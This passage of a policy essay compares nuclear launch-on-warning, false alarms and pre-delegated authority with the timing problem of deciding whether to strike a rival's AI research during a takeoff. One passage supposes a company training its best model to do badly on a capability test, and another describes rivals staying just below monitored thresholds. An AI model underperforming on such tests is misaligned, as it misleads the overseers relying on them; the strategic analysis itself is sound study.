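In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, the players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. RAND has since developed a game called Breakwater to study preventive attacks directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game's purpose is to learn when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The game covers attacks meant to secure a lead as well as attacks meant to stop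 the other side from reaching AGI first, so it allows for a strike by the leader, which Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely.

Breakwater also examines how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks that players will take. RAND describes its first findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they don't measure how often players attack. Repeated plays could test the bargaining argument if the designers changed only the expected length of the takeoff. If the argument is right, players should attack more often as the expected length falls from years to months. If the expected length falls to weeks, they should attack before the takeoff begins or not at all.

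In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, David Frelinger said that "self-induced fears" about AGI could make the international system less stable, because states would be acting on expectations about the future. His co-author Karl Mueller warned against assuming that one state will inevitably dominate the world after crossing some threshold. A game can test how strongly that assumption affects decisions, but not whether it is true. To find out, a government would have to study its own submarines, missiles and command networks. The results might reassure it even if its estimate of the takeoff didn't change.

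## What launch on warning shows about deciding under a deadline

The United States and Russia have prepared for decades to decide under a much shorter deadline than an AI takeoff would probably set. Long-range missiles fired by one at the other would take about half an hour to arrive. The target's leader would have only a few of those minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, which means firing the country's own missiles before the attack can destroy them. American officials have argued about this choice since the late 1950s, and false alarms have tested the warning systems of both countries.

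### The nuclear timeline

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American procedure minute by minute. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for land-based missiles in the early 1970s.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Russia launches its missiles |
| 1 | An American satellite detects the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America |
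| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order |
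| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin launching |

In the terms used for AI, the detection lag is one minute and the warning time is 26 to 29 minutes. The response takes 26 minutes from detection to the last silo launch, which leaves zero to three minutes of slack. The president starts deliberating before the radars have confirmed the attack, and confirmation may use up five of the seven minutes set aside for deliberation.

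Other estimates of the decision time vary because they count different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The writer Annie Jacobsen, quoted in *New Politics*, puts the time at six minutes. Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have at best two or three minutes to weigh the options, because confirming that the attack is real takes so much of the half hour.

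A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. On the path that needs the least energy, a ballistic missile takes about 10 minutes to travel 1,500 km and 15 minutes to travel 3,000 km, and a flatter path is quicker. That would leave 9 to 14 minutes of warning for a procedure that takes 26, a shortfall of 12 to 17 minutes. National Security Archive (2019), a collection of declassified documents, describes a 1981 Pentagon study of an attack that began with submarine missiles. The study found that there would be only 3.5 minutes to assess the warning, make a decision and send the order before the missiles hit the command systems. It rated the chance of success as extremely low, and this danger is one reason states have considered giving commanders authority in advance.

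Faster equipment has shortened only some of the steps. One study from the 1970s allowed 11 minutes for launch crews to receive, check and carry out an order. Blair later told the Archive that crews needed three minutes at most. The time a president needs to understand what is happening has not fallen by a comparable amount.

### Why silos create the pressure

The deadline exists because land-based missiles sit in silos, underground tubes that can't move and whose locations an attacker knows. *Insuring Survivability* (1980) quotes Harold Brown, then the defence secretary, telling Congress to assume that a surprise attack could destroy the land-based missiles "within a very short time". A president who waited for the attack to land might lose them all.

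Submarines at sea are much harder to find than silos, so they don't have to launch before the attack arrives. In Blair's timeline they begin firing five to thirteen minutes after the first explosions. In 1970 Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator, saw three answers to the vulnerability of silos: acquire the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or move the missiles to sea. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis.

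Supporters of launch on warning argued that the threat alone would deter an attack, because Soviet planners would have much less reason to strike silos that might be empty when their warheads arrived. Some officials wanted the ability to launch on warning without a declared policy of doing so, and a 1981 directive by President Reagan aimed to keep Soviet planners uncertain. Pentagon analysts under President Carter accepted that the option might strengthen deterrence, but objected that a president shouldn't have to decide on retaliation in a few minutes. Later presidents, including George W. Bush and Barack Obama, criticised the posture but kept it.

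The AI equivalent of a silo is anything a rival's new capability would disable. A state whose submarines could still retaliate after a rival's takeoff would have less reason to strike before that takeoff. But the state would have to be confident that its submarines could withstand technology nobody had built yet, whereas Nitze could compare silos with missiles that already existed.

### Four false alarms

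On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which assesses warnings for the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet attack that grew to 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive's count. Someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning system. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Brown's explanation for President Carter.

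According to Brown, officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies in less than a minute, and an emergency conference dismissed the warning in less than six. NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but neither the radars, which were working normally, nor the satellites had detected any. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president could command the armed forces in a nuclear war.

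Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to secret records, though he also had a reason to reassure the president.

In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused two more alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated them for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

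To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was turning some of the zeros into twos at random. All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts' screens showed different attacks. Engineers reproduced the fault on 6 June while looking for its cause, and some bomber crews started their engines again.

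The Soviet alarm of September 1983 came from the sensors themselves. A new satellite system indicated that one American missile had been launched, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm. He later explained that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. By his account, he was certain the alarm was false only after about 23 minutes, when nothing had landed. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

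In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the operators. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and they were unsure for several minutes, until the rocket was clearly heading away from Russia.

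In all four cases, people had a second source of information or could judge whether the attack made sense. Brown thought the 1979 alarm showed that human judgement could override computer mistakes, and Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. But after three incidents in May and June 1980, Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive.

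Luck also played a part. Tension between the superpowers was low in November 1979, which made officers more sceptical, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The random numbers of June 1980 were also easy to dismiss. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began while they were investigating a computer fault, which we cannot learn from false alarms.

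### How an AI deadline would differ

A missile launch is sudden and visible to satellites, and the missile's path shows roughly when it will land. By contrast, a company could hand its research over to AI systems gradually, without outsiders seeing anything. People also learn within about half an hour whether a nuclear alarm was real, because by then warheads have either landed or not. A government that bombed a rival's data centres, however, might never learn whether it had stopped an intelligence explosion or an ordinary software project.

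With months available, a government could collect more evidence, consult its allies and talk to its rival, which a president can't do in seven minutes. But checking an AI alarm would also take far longer. In November 1979, officers needed less than six minutes, about a fifth of a missile's half-hour flight, to dismiss the apparent attack. In Li and colleagues' illustrative model, with improvements of 10%, a perfect observer needs about 11 of the 17 months, or two-thirds, to confirm an acceleration. A deadline of more than a year could therefore leave a smaller share of the available time for action than a missile attack does.

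The purpose of the response would also differ. A president who launches on warning believes the enemy has already attacked. A government that sabotages a rival's AI research would be acting against a danger that might never arrive, so an error would make it the aggressor. The rival would also find it harder to avoid provoking a response. Soviet leaders could avoid American retaliation by not firing their missiles, but a company might automate its research for commercial reasons without knowing which step another government would treat as an attack.

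Military planners know roughly what a nuclear warhead does to a silo or a city. In Blair's timeline, the head of Strategic Command can describe the likely consequences of each option in about a minute, mainly in terms of Russian civilian deaths. Nobody could give a similar briefing on a takeoff, because it would require estimating how soon better AI would become military power and how long sabotage would delay it, and experts disagree about both by years.

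The people who run the nuclear warning system also practise constantly. Blair recalled rehearsing launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings in the 18 months to June 1980, almost seven a day. Officers held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, about two a week. Only four warnings led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference, and none led to the final stage, which would have included the president.

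One of the four conferences concerned real missiles. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched several from near the Kuril Islands for training, and one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo in the National Security Archive, the conference ended after five minutes, when the officers could tell that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

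Officers who had seen thousands of harmless signals could recognise one. No government has a comparable record of suspected intelligence explosions, so officials would have little idea how often such alarms are false. Even in the nuclear case, the person who decides practises least. New Politics quotes Dan Karbler, a retired general, who believes Reagan was the last president to take part in one of the exercises.

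### What carries over

The clearest common danger is that people accept weaker evidence when time is short. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 American manual on missile warning. For attacks on the United States, warning must be timely, accurate and unambiguous. Missiles fired at American forces in a region such as the Middle East arrive sooner, so regional commanders use "assured" warning, which puts speed first at the risk of more false reports. In peacetime an operator must take two actions to release a regional warning, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis.

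This is a sensible trade if the warning only sends soldiers to their shelters, since a false alarm does them little harm. It would be much more dangerous if the response were an attack. A government that feared a fast takeoff would be under the same pressure to lower its standard of proof, and its mistakes would be harder to undo. American planners made a similar distinction around 1960. They were willing to launch bombers on a warning because they could recall them, but doubted that the United States should fire missiles, which it could not recall, on a warning alone.

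A second danger is relying on a single channel of information. The American system uses both satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars, which track the missile itself. If each system gave one ten-minute false alarm a year, at unrelated times, the two alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. In the 1970s analysts at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas called the chance of matching false alarms "infinitesimal".

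That calculation works only if the errors are independent. In 1979 and 1980 the faults were in equipment that handled data from the sensors, so a single error could look like an entire attack. Officers caught the errors because some command posts also had direct lines to the sensors.

A government watching a rival's AI research could mistake one source for several. Suppose a spy, an intercepted email and a leaked report all indicate that AI systems now do 90% of a company's research. If the figure came from the same internal presentation in all three cases, they are one piece of evidence, and the presentation could be wrong. Satellite images of the company's data centres would be independent evidence, but they can't show whether people or AI systems are doing the research. The errors of 1979 and 1980 were accidents, but an AI company could also plant false information.

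The third danger is that officials choose an option because it is ready. Blair notes that a launch order is half the length of a tweet, because it selects from plans that already exist. In 1979 William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, objected to the war plan's option for launch under attack, which is essentially another name for launch on warning. He said planners had added it without thinking enough about its targets. The missiles would hit some conventional military sites and "empty Soviet silos", and might provoke a major Soviet response. Explosions from this first wave could also destroy American warheads that arrived a few minutes later. He recommended cancelling the option, without success.

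A prepared strike on an AI project could have the same flaw. Planners who had spent years studying a company's largest data centre would find it the easiest target to recommend, even if the company had already copied its models elsewhere. The strike would then carry most of the risk of war while destroying something the project no longer needed. A government with several weeks to decide could more easily avoid this mistake, because it would have time to check whether its plan still matched the situation.

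### Better sensors and faster warning

Tools for detecting an attack earlier can make a crisis worse, even though earlier detection would seem to help with all of this. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues describe how Cold War sensors mostly watched from a distance. Radars and satellites could detect an attack without entering the other country, and were little help in starting one. Drones, cyber operations and newer satellites can get closer or follow individual missile launchers, so the country being watched may see them as preparation for a strike. It might then disperse its weapons or use them before it loses them.

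A government that starts tracking a rival's missiles for its own protection may also discover that it could destroy them, and be tempted to do so. Hersman and colleagues call this danger provocation. They add that if the same satellites are used for nuclear warning and ordinary warfare, an attack on those satellites could look like the start of a nuclear war. They also warn that leaders may freeze or judge badly if they receive too much information from technology they don't trust.

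Provocation may be an especially serious problem with AI because a government would probably have to enter a company's networks to observe automated research, and spying on a network uses much the same methods as attacking it. Engineers who found foreign code on their training computers couldn't easily tell whether it was meant to copy test results or ruin the next model. If the discovery led the company to hide its work and hurry, the spying government could lose more warning time than it had gained. Hersman and colleagues also think monitoring can be reassuring if it confirms a promise not to attack. Monitoring is more likely to reassure the other side if that side has agreed to it.

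Armed forces are also adding AI to their own warning systems. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that these systems can flag unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still need time to judge what it means. When China held large exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not be sure whether they were a political signal or preparation for war, and software that detected them sooner would not have resolved that uncertainty.

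Faster warning gives leaders more time only if they use it to interpret the evidence. One commentator worries that they will instead take precautions, such as moving forces or consulting allies in public, and that the other side will react. The commentator suggests asking four questions before acting on an AI-assisted warning: will others see the response, can it be reversed, does it create commitments, and does it close off other choices? Nobody has tested this proposal in a crisis.

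The bomber crews' response in June 1980 passes most of this test, since they started their engines and then shut them down, but launching silo missiles fails it completely. For AI, a government could quietly assign more analysts to study a rival's laboratory and reassign them later if the alarm proved false. Destructive code planted there might also stay secret at first, but if the rival found it, the government would have trouble proving that it had never meant to use it.

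## Authority given in advance and automatic triggers

A government that doubts it will have time to deliberate during a takeoff can settle some questions beforehand. It can do this in four ways, which differ in how much is left to decide once the takeoff begins.

With a *prepared plan*, officials choose the targets, build the tools and draft the orders, and the leader decides only whether to use them. *Delegated authority* lets a subordinate make that decision under stated conditions. With a *public threat tied to a threshold*, a government announces what it will do if a rival crosses a certain line. It can still back down, but it loses credibility if it does. With *fully automatic action*, a stated event triggers the response without a further decision.

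Preparing plans in advance probably saves the most time. Past preventive strikes suggest that having plans and weapons ready can cut the response time from 6–8 months to 1–2 weeks. Delegating or automating the decision could then save at most those remaining 1–2 weeks, unless the leader was unconvinced, as President Bush was about Syria in 2007. An automatic rule would have avoided the months he spent in doubt, but it would also have prevented him from refusing.

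### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

President Dwight Eisenhower began to delegate nuclear authority in the mid-1950s, first for air defence over American territory. He issued a broader authorisation on 22 May 1957 and spent much of the next three years revising the detailed instructions, which Burr (2001) published after the government declassified them. Eisenhower worried that a Soviet attack might leave no time to consult him or cut his communications. In either case, a few top commanders, including the head of Strategic Air Command, could use nuclear weapons on their own authority.

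The rules were stricter where a mistake would be worse. According to the National Security Archive, a 1964 summary for President Johnson shows that commanders could act without consulting him only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. If Soviet forces attacked the United States or its troops abroad, a commander first had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as his command's survival allowed. If that failed and only troops abroad were under attack, the commander could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory.

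The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* also limited the authority to the time before the commander could reach the president, and required him to make sure he did not assume it "through accident or misinformation". According to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a February 1957 draft required commanders to use no more weapons than necessary and report immediately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to warn the crews of manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

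Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command the authority would go. In June 1958 he remarked that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven people to read the instructions. But he accepted serious risks. Burr notes that the instructions mostly didn't distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a conventional invasion.

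Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, and the public learned of it only in the early 1980s. Secrecy lowered the risk of the dispute with allies that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had feared. The instructions could save time, but they could do little to deter an adversary that didn't know about them.

Eisenhower's commanders would have acted after an attack had begun and when they couldn't consult the president. With AI, a government would be responding to evidence of research, and its leader could probably still be consulted for months. The case for delegation is therefore much weaker, unless the government expects a cyberattack to cut its own communications.

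### How much Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, had three officers on duty in a bunker, although it is reputed to have been able to start a nuclear war by itself. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes sensors that looked for the flash, ground tremors and air pressure of nuclear explosions. Command missiles would then fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to any surviving long-range missiles.

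IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* relays a Wired article by Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. By Thompson's account, Perimeter came into service in 1985 and stayed mostly dormant unless a senior official switched it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. On this evidence, Perimeter automatically detected attacks, transferred authority and transmitted orders, but left the final decision to launch to those officers. The account rests on interviews, and outsiders can't check it against the system's records.

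In the same article, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another former Soviet official said Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who was sure the country could retaliate even after his death had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But the guarantee was far from complete. General Viktor Yesin, quoted on the blog Russian Defense Policy, said that Perimeter still worked and had improved, but that by the time it was used, Russia would have few missiles left.

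A trigger for attacking AI research could not calm leaders in the same way. A country can still retaliate after a nuclear attack if some of its missiles survive, but sabotage is useless once a rival has a decisive advantage. The trigger would therefore have to go off before the harm it was meant to prevent, when the evidence was weakest.

### North Korea's nuclear law

Under a North Korean law of 8 September 2022, if an attack endangers the command system for the country's nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The strike would follow an operation plan decided in advance, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

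Even so, people would probably carry it out. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), from the North Korea analysis website 38 North, points to another clause, under which a command organisation assists the leader, Kim Jong Un, from decision to execution. The analysts think Kim would prepare or record an order in advance, and that surviving officials would transmit it without reconsidering.

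They compare this arrangement with several alternatives. Kim could name a successor to take over nuclear command, let officers settle the details after he had ordered a strike, or give them authority to act if they lost contact with him. He could also delegate authority only over short-range weapons. Each alternative would require him to trust someone else with nuclear weapons, and he often replaces his generals. The automatic model protects his sole authority, but it gives an enemy a strong reason to target him. It would also put him under pressure to use the weapons early if he doubted that the order would get through.

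The law's other conditions for nuclear use need even more judgement. No sensor can measure whether an attack on important strategic targets is "imminent" or whether a situation is causing a "catastrophic crisis" for the state, two of the conditions listed in CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*.

In May 2026 the South Korean government released the text of North Korea's revised constitution. Under Article 89, Kim may delegate authority for a nuclear counterstrike to the Nuclear Forces Command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) describes this as a public statement of existing plans, while the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) describes it as a new delegation model. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (2026) presented the automatic strike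 as an update, in almost the same words as the 2022 law. North Korea published the constitution itself that November (Reddy, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, 2026). Analysts can read the rules and still disagree about who would decide. A state trying to tell whether a rival's AI trigger was really automatic would have the same difficulty.

### The sanctions snapback against Iran

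The United Nations has used a trigger that involved no weapons. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, included a procedure known as snapback. If a participant notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, the earlier UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

The procedure reversed the usual effect of a veto. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions. Here, the earlier sanctions came back unless the Council passed a resolution to stop them, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

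France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed on 26 September. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

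Thirty days is fast for the Security Council, but the automatic part began only after three governments chose to start it, about six years after Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019. It settled only the legal question. Russia and China rejected the snapback as invalid, so its practical effect depended on which countries enforced it.

In the hypothetical case with 3 months of slack, a 30-day clock would use up a third of it. That might be worthwhile if the rival used the month to open its data centres to inspectors. The clock would not help if nobody dared to start it for years.

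### What would set off an AI trigger

Each of the four forms could apply to a rival's automated research, but they would leave different decisions for the day.

| Form | Hypothetical use against automated research | Decision left for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared plan | Cyber tools and a target list for the rival's main data centres | Whether to attack, and how |
| Delegated authority | A commander may disrupt a training run if two agencies confirm automated research and the leader is out of reach | Whether the conditions hold |
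| Public threat | An announcement that fully automated research will lead to sabotage | Whether to carry out the threat |
| Automatic action | AI chips that stop working unless both states renew a licence | None, once the rule is in force |

The last example combines two ideas from *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper lists joint off-switches among the measures that could make MAIM more stable. It also suggests that chips could need regular cryptographic authorisation to keep running, mainly to make stolen and smuggled chips less useful. As with the snapback, the penalty would take effect if nobody acted. But the rival would first have to agree to install such chips, so this form needs a treaty, while a state could adopt the other three alone.

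All except the prepared plan need a condition that someone can check, and each of the obvious candidates has a weakness.

A compute level is the easiest trigger to observe. Governments already use such levels for milder purposes. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations must notify the European Commission. But a company could automate its research on chips it already owned without reaching a higher limit, or exceed that limit just by running a large commercial service.

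The share of research that AI systems do is much closer to what a rival fears, but measuring it depends on company records and on how the work is counted. Suppose the limit is 90% of all changes to a company's code, and AI systems make 900 of 1,000 changes. If the staff split each of their 100 changes in two, the AI share falls to 82% even though the work is the same.

A capability test could measure whether a model can do a research project unaided. The rival would need access to the company's best internal model to run the test, and the company could submit a weaker model or train its best one to do badly. A pass would also show only that the model could automate research, so a government that attacked because of the result might be attacking a company that still employed people to do its research.

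No government is publicly known to have tied an attack, or any other fixed response, to a rival's progress in AI research. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that states did not yet operate on MAIM's principles. CNAS's 2026 paper recommended an exercise to work out when the United States might intervene, which suggests there was no agreed answer. AI triggers therefore seem to exist only as proposals, though a government could have adopted one and kept it secret, as Eisenhower did with his instructions.

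### The dispute over red lines

Wildeford and Delaney think the lack of a clear red line is one of MAIM's main weaknesses. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a state could advance in steps too small to justify a response. For example, a company could increase its training compute by 10% every month without any single month standing out, and after two years it would be using almost ten times as much.

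Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that MAIM does have a red line, which is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They accept that a threat tied to a vague term such as "AGI" would not work. They say that if fully autonomous research turned out to be too close to superintelligence, better monitoring would let states set an earlier line. Either line would work only if other states could tell that a rival had crossed it.

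Defenders of MAIM also argue that a threat can work without an exact line. Delaney notes that nobody has specified what a Russian jet near NATO territory would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no intrusion would be punished. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laws often use terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain behaviour. However, courts have applied that word to a great many cases, and air forces have decades of experience intercepting aircraft. States have no such record of responding to AI research.

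Delaney expects gradual escalation, starting with minor sabotage, to show the United States where China's limits are. This is the most persuasive reply if the takeoff is slow, but a fast takeoff would leave time for only a few such exchanges, and the United States would have to know who was behind the sabotage.

These replies are much better reasons for ambiguity in public threats than for ambiguity in delegated authority or automatic triggers. Uncertainty may make a rival cautious, but a commander has to know when he may act, and a computer needs an exact condition. A government that relies on ambiguity must therefore leave the decision to its leaders and accept the time they take to make it.

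### False alarms and the cost of checking

Even an exact condition can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose a government investigates 1,000 suspicions that a rival has automated its research, and only 2% of them, or 20, are correct. Its test catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly raises the alarm in 5% of the others. It therefore gives 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is

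18 / (18 + 49) = 27%

Nearly three out of four alarms in this example are false, even though the test sounds accurate, because incorrect suspicions far outnumber correct ones. All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of suspicions that are correct. If that share were 20%, about 82% of the alarms would be real.

In the earlier bargaining example, if the alarm was real and the takeoff was intermediate, attacking was worth 2.4 and waiting at most 1. If the alarm was false, attacking was worth 3 and continued peace 5. With these payoffs, a government should attack only if it is more than about 59% sure the alarm is real, so a single alarm with a 27% chance of being real is not enough.

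A second signal helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first signal's. With the same accuracy, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 true alarms and only 2.5 of the 49 false ones, raising the chance that a confirmed alarm is real to 87%. But if the second signal repeated half of the first's false alarms, for instance because both relied on the same informant, the chance would rise only to 40%.

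Checking also takes time. In the earlier example, the response takes 4 months and 3 to 11 months remain. The table shows what would happen in the 1,000 cases if the second signal took 2 months to arrive, with counts rounded to whole numbers.

| Rule | Real: attack in time | Real: attack too late | Real: no attack | False: mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the first alarm, with a 4-month response | 16 | 2 | 2 | 49 |
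| Wait for the second signal, with a 4-month response | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Wait for the second signal, with a 2-week response | 16 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Waiting prevents almost all the mistaken attacks, but a slow government has six fewer successes if it waits. A government that can respond in two weeks loses almost nothing by waiting. Prepared plans can therefore reduce mistaken attacks, provided that leaders use the time they save to check the evidence. An automatic trigger that fired on the first alarm would eliminate that benefit.

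An automatic trigger would also repeat its test for as long as it was switched on. If it had a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, it would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Requiring two independent alarms in the same month would cut this to about 3%.

### Forged signals, evasion and credibility

The calculation assumes that errors are accidental, but a third party might cause them deliberately. A country that wanted the United States and China to fight could break into a laboratory's network and plant records of research that never took place. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another nation's communication patterns and coding style, which would make a forgery harder to expose.

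A forger who knew the rule would imitate both signals. If forgers did this in 1% of the false cases, there would be about 12 mistaken confirmations for every 16 correct ones, and the chance that a confirmed alarm was real would fall from 87% to 57%. Keeping the rule secret would make forgery harder, but it would also prevent the rule from deterring anyone.

A public threshold also gives the rival a reason to stop just short of it. Suppose a state threatens to attack once AI does 90% of a company's research. If AI systems finish their share instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes ten times as fast as it would without AI at a 90% share, and about nine times as fast at 89%. The company could therefore stay at 89% and lose little speed. A threshold of 50% would limit the speed-up to a factor of two, but companies might soon cross it in the ordinary course of business,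 judging by how quickly the share reported by Anthropic rose in 2026.

If the threshold is set well before the dangerous stage, a rival that stays below it has not evaded the threat, because it has done what the threat was meant to make it do. But it is hard to know where that stage begins, and a fixed threshold could become outdated as software improves.

The best argument for automatic action is that it makes the threat of a response more credible. A rival may expect leaders to back down when the time comes, but it could not count on that if nobody had the power to stop the response. However, to prove that the response was automatic, a government would have to reveal how the trigger worked, which would also show the rival how to avoid it. Most leaders would probably keep a way to switch it off, so the rival could still hope they would use it.

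The rival might also make commitments. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. If China had an automatic trigger for such an attack and the United States carried out its promise, a false alarm could start a war that neither government had chosen.

An automatic step is much less dangerous if the government can reverse it. Eisenhower's commanders could recall their bombers, and Iran had 30 days to avoid the return of sanctions. A first alarm about AI research could automatically summon the leader's advisers, start a search for independent evidence and send the rival a demand for an explanation. In the example above, this would mean 49 unnecessary meetings for every 18 useful ones, instead of 49 unnecessary attacks.

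## Ways to lengthen the interval

Governments and AI companies could take steps before a takeoff begins to give officials more time to act on what they learn in an emergency meeting. They could slow the research, reveal it sooner, rehearse the response, or make states harder to overpower. The table applies these changes one at a time to the hypothetical case introduced earlier, in which a rival has 3 months of slack.

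| Change (invented figures, in months) | Time to decisive advantage | Detection lag | Response time | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Research runs at half speed | 24 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Rival learns of the research sooner | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rival has rehearsed its decision | 12 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Rival's forces can hold out for another year | 24 | 5 | 4 | 15 |

Halving the speed of research adds 12 months to the time to advantage but only 7 to the slack. If the rival notices the research at a certain stage of progress, slower progress also delays detection. Better-protected forces add the full 12 months to the slack, because the research continues at its usual speed and its signs appear no later.

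### Slowing the research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to gain "an extra year or two": outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators don't slow research by themselves, so most of the extra time would have to come from the other two steps, which no company can take alone.

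A year would be long enough for even the slower preventive strikes of the past, which took six to eight months. But a one-year pause might not delay a decisive advantage by a full year, because factories would keep making chips. Suppose a project needs six more months of research with its present chips and stops for a year, during which its owner doubles the number of chips. In the feedback equation at λ = 1, the remaining research then takes three months instead of six. The project finishes 15 months from now instead of six, a delay of nine months. At λ = 1.4, the delay is about eight months. Limiting new chips would preserve more of the delay, and other states could check the limit more easily than the pause itself.

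The main objection to pausing alone is that the leader loses some of its lead. If it is three months ahead, a two-week pause leaves it two and a half months ahead, and a one-year pause leaves it nine months behind. After the longer pause, its rival would no longer need to fear it, and the former leader would have to worry about its own warning time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this view of the competition in November, calling a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

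The United States has tried to slow China instead. In the same week as the leaders' meeting in November, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. If China were about to pull ahead, such limits would give the United States more time. But they don't delay an American advantage, and they bring it closer if it depends on the gap between the two countries. China would then have less time to respond and more reason to act early.

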